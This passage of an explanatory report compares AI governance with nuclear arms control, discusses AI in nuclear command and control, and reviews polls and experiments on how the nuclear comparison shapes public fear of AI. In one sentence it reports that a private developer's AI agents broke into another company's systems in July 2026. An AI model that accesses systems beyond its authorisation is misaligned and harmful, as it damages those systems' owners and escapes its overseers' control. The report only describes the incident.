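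Panda answers that "fissile material is not compute". How dangerous a model is depends on its data, design and training methods as well as the number of chips. Suppose a treaty limited the computing power used to train a model. If researchers then found a method that needed only half as much, a company could legally build a system that would previously have needed twice the limit. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and they might learn of the new method too late. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using chips to govern AI, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the spread of a finished model has no nuclear equivalent.

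Counting chips could still be worthwhile, because a limit that slows the largest projects might give governments more time, even if it misses some smaller ones. But it wouldn't provide the assurance that comes from accounting for every kilogram of plutonium.

Private ownership makes it harder to impose limits on AI. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Several participants at the Washington roundtable criticised treating the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, because the US government doesn't build most of the leading systems and can't rely on secrecy or direct control. But governments regulate many things they don't own. The Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and private utilities run nuclear reactors under strict rules. Private ownership is therefore a much stronger objection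 to a new Manhattan Project than to safety regulation.

Commercial benefits may be a bigger obstacle to restricting AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, because its power stations can run on imported fuel without it making material for a bomb. But Klyman and Piliero note that an AI system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make nerve agents. A government that bans the system may lose the medicines too. The US faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear technology. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean research school, describes how the US kept the technology almost entirely for military use in the 1940s, then changed course in the 1950s because it feared that restrictions on business would leave the country behind.

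The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with the conflict through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would offer something similar for AI, with domestic safety rules, shared benefits, and restrictions on supplies to countries that don't join. Panda expects such a bargain to be very hard to reach, because countries with advanced AI, countries close to it, and countries without it want different things.

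Some critics conclude that the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argue that it distorts the debate about regulation. Klyman and Piliero would keep some of its lessons but borrow more from agreements that restrict behaviour instead of technology. In 2015, for example, the US and China pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from being able to. A US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could adapt it to warn each other of AI accidents or large training runs.

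Participants at the roundtable similarly found the nuclear comparison informative but incomplete. They doubted that anyone could recreate the whole system of nuclear inspections for AI, and favoured smaller steps such as voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts. The warning channel that Bessent announced is one such step. It is meant to let the US and China warn each other promptly about serious incidents, a much more modest aim than inspecting each other's AI projects.

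### AI in nuclear command is a separate worry

The fear that AI could help start a nuclear war is different from the claim that AI resembles a nuclear weapon. A government could keep AI out of its nuclear weapons systems and still be in danger from a superintelligent system in a private data centre, while a crude program that misclassified a flock of birds as incoming missiles could contribute to a nuclear war even if nobody ever built advanced AI.

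Films have combined fears of AI and nuclear weapons for decades. AI Frontiers traces the idea back to *The Invisible Boy* in 1957, and in the *Terminator* films an AI called Skynet launches nuclear missiles itself. This makes some poll answers harder to interpret. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could destroy humanity may be imagining Skynet, and might be reassured if AI were kept away from nuclear weapons.

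In a widely reported study from King's College London, AI models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. AI Frontiers argues that the result is of little use for predicting real wars, because no leader would hand that decision to AI. A US law calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. None of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military concerned nuclear decisions.

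The claim about leaders is too strong. Austin Long of MIT, in another essay for the Washington roundtable, describes Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once activated, and if certain conditions were met, it would have allowed a nuclear launch without further orders from the country's leaders. Long thinks a similar system could appeal to a ruler who fears a surprise attack but doesn't trust anyone enough to name a successor. The Soviet leadership was in roughly that position.

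For most countries, the more immediate danger is that AI leaves people less time to think. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers reports that hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around defences, could cut this to less than 10 minutes. One panellist at the roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats a chance to talk. Long points out that the risk also depends on what the AI does. Using it to predict when a missile needs maintenance is fairly safe, while letting it recommend a response to the president is much riskier.

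*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) discusses the arrival of AI alongside plans by the US, China and Russia to modernise their nuclear arsenals. The US and China have made some progress on controlling military AI. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both countries keep the agreement, it covers only their armed forces. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 belonged to a private developer and were not acting on military orders.

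## Whether the nuclear comparison changes public opinion

Researchers, executives and politicians have compared AI to nuclear weapons for years, but no published experiment seems to have tested how the comparison affects people who hear it. Indirect evidence suggests that it may make AI more frightening, because people dread nuclear war, but may also make AI seem like one more remote danger that only governments can deal with, which is how many Americans think about nuclear weapons.

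### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would give two groups the same warning about AI and add the nuclear comparison to only one version. Hou and colleagues came closest with their packet of warnings, which said that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". But all 97 readers saw that sentence among pages of other warnings, so we can't tell how much it changed their views, if at all. The next sentence, about a ticking clock and the need for immediate action, could have worried people on its own.

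Deleting the sentence still wouldn't isolate the effect of the word "nuclear", because it would also remove a claim about how large the danger is. A third group should therefore read about an equally large catastrophe with no mention of nuclear weapons, such as AI killing hundreds of millions of people. If that version alarmed readers just as much, the scale of the harm would explain their alarm without the nuclear comparison.

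Pollsters could run a simpler test with a question they already have. In 2023, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Half of a new sample could get the same statement with only pandemics in it. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65%, each half would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 people.

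The effect may well be smaller than that. In an earlier experiment, telling people in one sentence that AI "could spell the end of humanity" barely changed their support for developing it, and a nuclear comparison is often just as short.

### How people rank AI beside nuclear war

People usually put nuclear war ahead of AI when researchers ask about both, but the gap depends on the question. In a survey published in 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 people in the US to rate the likelihood and impact of global risks from a list of 15. In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, while YouGov asked Americans about each cause separately that month. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people in the UK named the three most likely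 causes of extinction in the next 100 years without seeing a list.

| What people judged | Source | Nuclear weapons or war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of the risk (US, published 2019) | GovAI | 49%* | 45% |
| At least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity (US, 2023) | YouGov | 70% | 44% |
| Single most likely cause of extinction (US, 2023) | Rethink Priorities | 42% | 4% |
| One of the three likeliest causes, unprompted (UK, 2024) | Rethink Priorities | 42%* | 9% |

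\* Includes other weapons of mass destruction.

The two American polls from April 2023 look very different mainly because Rethink Priorities let people choose only one cause. So its 4% figure for AI doesn't mean that Americans considered AI a tenth as dangerous as nuclear war.

In the 2019 survey, AI and weapons of mass destruction had similar scores for likelihood but very different scores for impact. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact score of all 15 risks (3.04), while AI (2.29) scored above only climate change. If the nuclear comparison changes public opinion, it may therefore do so mainly by convincing people that AI could do much more harm than they had assumed. But it could also backfire, because people who consider nuclear war the worst thing that could happen may decide that anyone who puts a chatbot in the same category is exaggerating.

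These surveys are now mostly of historical interest, because AI has become a much more familiar worry. In 2016, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction, and YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise after ChatGPT became popular.

More recent American data measure fear instead of likelihood. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11* (2025) found that 53.7% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons, 49.8% of North Korea doing so, and 49.2% of AI replacing people at work. Marketplace reports that in Chapman University's 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third among fears, just behind another world war and well above Iran using nuclear weapons.

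In this survey, though, the AI fears that have caught up with fear of nuclear weapons are about politics, the economy and work, not extinction. People can fear AI as much as they fear a nuclear attack without thinking the two dangers are alike.

### Do metaphors change what people want done?

Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon is partly a factual claim and partly a metaphor, and the evidence that metaphors change policy preferences is mixed. In the best-known experiment, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus, and readers of the beast version were more supportive of law enforcement. When Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 and added a version without a metaphor, they found that the metaphors made no difference.

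In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment in a nationally representative online survey to test how descriptions and pictures affected opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text that presented AI as social progress were more supportive than those who read one that presented it as a Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect on their own, but they changed the effects of the texts.

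Pandora's box resembles the bomb in that people release something they can't put back. But the experiment compared a hopeful message with an alarming one, so it doesn't show whether the image itself had any effect. Readers might have reacted the same way to a plain statement that AI will do more harm than good. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording had little effect and concluded that a text's content may matter more than its style.

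Communications researchers have also looked for metaphors that help people understand AI. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the US research group FrameWorks Institute, lists seven that the group tried out in interviews with 50 people. The metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. All seven were meant to explain how AI can reproduce human bias, so the interviews can't show how people would respond to a metaphor about catastrophe.

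The public's own ideas about AI don't seem to involve bombs much either. When FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define AI, their answers fell into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence, humans create it, it is a kind of computation, or it is a sentient and autonomous being. *From Tools to Thieves*, a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues that Hou and colleagues cite, collected metaphors from the public, including the two in its title. People asked for a definition have little reason to mention weapons, so they may still associate AI with them. But their answers suggest that people who hear the nuclear comparison have very different ideas of what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as software for finding patterns may find the comparison absurd. Someone who imagines a machine with a will of its own may think it leaves out the most frightening part, which is that AI, unlike a bomb, could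 decide to do harm.

Those pictures can change fairly easily. After reading a one-sentence definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data, participants understood AI better on average, and the two most effective definitions made them focus less on the idea of AI as conscious. However, everyone read such a definition and answered the same nine questions before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

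### What people think of when they hear "nuclear"

If the comparison makes people feel about AI as they do about nuclear weapons, its effect depends on what those feelings are. *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (Fond, Volmert and colleagues, 2016), another FrameWorks Institute study, is based on interviews with 20 leaders in technology, the arts, business and communications, and 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago. The word "nuclear" immediately made participants think of danger, and they often mentioned Hiroshima. Yet they felt little responsibility for reducing that danger. They regarded complete disarmament as a fantasy (one described living in a peaceful world as "unicorns and rainbows") and trusted governments and the United Nations to manage nuclear weapons.

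Fond and colleagues concluded that campaigners gain little by stressing how dangerous nuclear weapons are, since people already know it. They also concluded that this emphasis may make the problem feel overwhelming unless campaigners explain what can be done. This conclusion fits research on other frightening messages, which tend to work better when they tell people how to respond.

The claim that nuclear weapons rank "exceptionally low" among Americans' concerns has weaker support. Fond and colleagues made it in their introduction, and 52 open-ended interviews can't establish how Americans rank their worries. Only five participants called themselves conservative. The interviews also took place in 2016, six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine revived the fear of nuclear war. In Chapman's 2025 survey, Russia using nuclear weapons was among the ten most common fears. But people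 can feel afraid when a survey mentions nuclear weapons and otherwise hardly think about them.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share of Britons who told YouGov that nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction rose to 61%, from 43% in January 2022. The shares for other causes barely changed, so alarm about nuclear weapons apparently didn't spread to other technologies by itself. But YouGov limited how many causes people could choose, which left little room for other shares to rise, and the news at the time wasn't comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

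Nuclear fear can fade within months too. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (*Apocalypse now or later?*, 2024) analysed the headlines of Italian online newspapers between March and July 2022 and surveyed a panel of 397 Italians three times over the same period. War news fell steadily, and so did respondents' estimates of the probability of nuclear war. Their feelings about the risk followed the emotional tone of the headlines, which became less fearful and more joyful between March and May. Women and older people started out more worried, and their views changed less.

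Coverage may have influenced these views, but events could have changed both the coverage and the views. Official nuclear threats also became less intense by May, so readers who noticed would have had good reason to relax regardless of the headlines. For AI, the study mainly suggests that the same comparison could have different effects at different times. An Italian who heard in March 2022 that AI was like a nuclear weapon would probably have had a more vivid fear in mind than one who heard it in July.

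### Deliberate attacks and runaway machines

The participants interviewed by Fond and colleagues associated nuclear power with accidents but nuclear weapons with deliberate attacks, often by an irrational leader who presses a button. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons to warn about loss of control may therefore make listeners think of misuse. Researchers could check this by asking people who have heard the comparison whether they worry more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI acting on its own, as Quinnipiac did in its September 2026 poll.

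A reactor meltdown is a closer match for an AI that its owners can no longer control. But the participants mostly thought nuclear power was worth the risk and trusted scientists to keep it safe, so comparing AI to a reactor might reassure them.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons could also increase support for building it faster. Participants worried about nuclear weapons falling into "the wrong hands", which implies that some countries can be trusted with them, and they usually had America in mind. Many also believed that the US needed the weapons to deter its enemies. Someone who thinks about AI in this way might want the US to develop it before China does, even though the person making the comparison hoped to slow everyone down.

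People who want a stronger military can also support cooperation. Respondents to the 2019 survey said whether the US should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Among those who had first read about the risks of an arms race, it was −0.12, but with roughly 500 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. A poll with questions only about treaties could miss an increase in support for an arms build-up, so researchers should ask about both.

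### Dread or helplessness?

The comparison could import dread, making AI feel more catastrophic and more urgent. Or it could import distance and helplessness, so that people accept that AI is dangerous but put it out of their minds. An experiment could distinguish between these predictions if it measured more than worry:

| What researchers would measure | If the comparison imports dread | If it imports distance and helplessness |
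|---|---|---|
| How bad an AI disaster would be | Worse | Worse, or no change |
| Worry about AI in daily life | More | No change, or less |
| How soon a disaster could happen | Sooner, or no change | Later |
| Belief that ordinary people can influence the outcome | No change | Weaker |
| Support for government action | More | More, or no change |
| Willingness to contact a representative | More | Less |

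Ratings of how bad a disaster would be can't distinguish between the predictions, because a hopeless problem can seem just as terrible as an urgent one. Support for government action is little better, since it is compatible with both dread and helplessness. The people Fond and colleagues interviewed were happy to leave the problem to governments because they felt unable to affect it. Measures of daily worry, perceived personal influence and willingness to act would be the most informative.

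Both predictions could also be right about different outcomes. A woman who hears the comparison might feel more frightened of AI and still not write to her senator, because she has never thought she could do anything about nuclear weapons either.

The case that the nuclear comparison increases dread is stronger for perceived severity, since people gave weapons of mass destruction a much higher impact score than AI. The case that it makes people feel helpless rests mostly on a small set of interviews about nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that the feeling carries over to AI. AI may also seem remote without the comparison. In Jain's poll, nearly all the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it off their list of top issues. Fond and colleagues described much the same mixture of fear and inattention toward the bomb.
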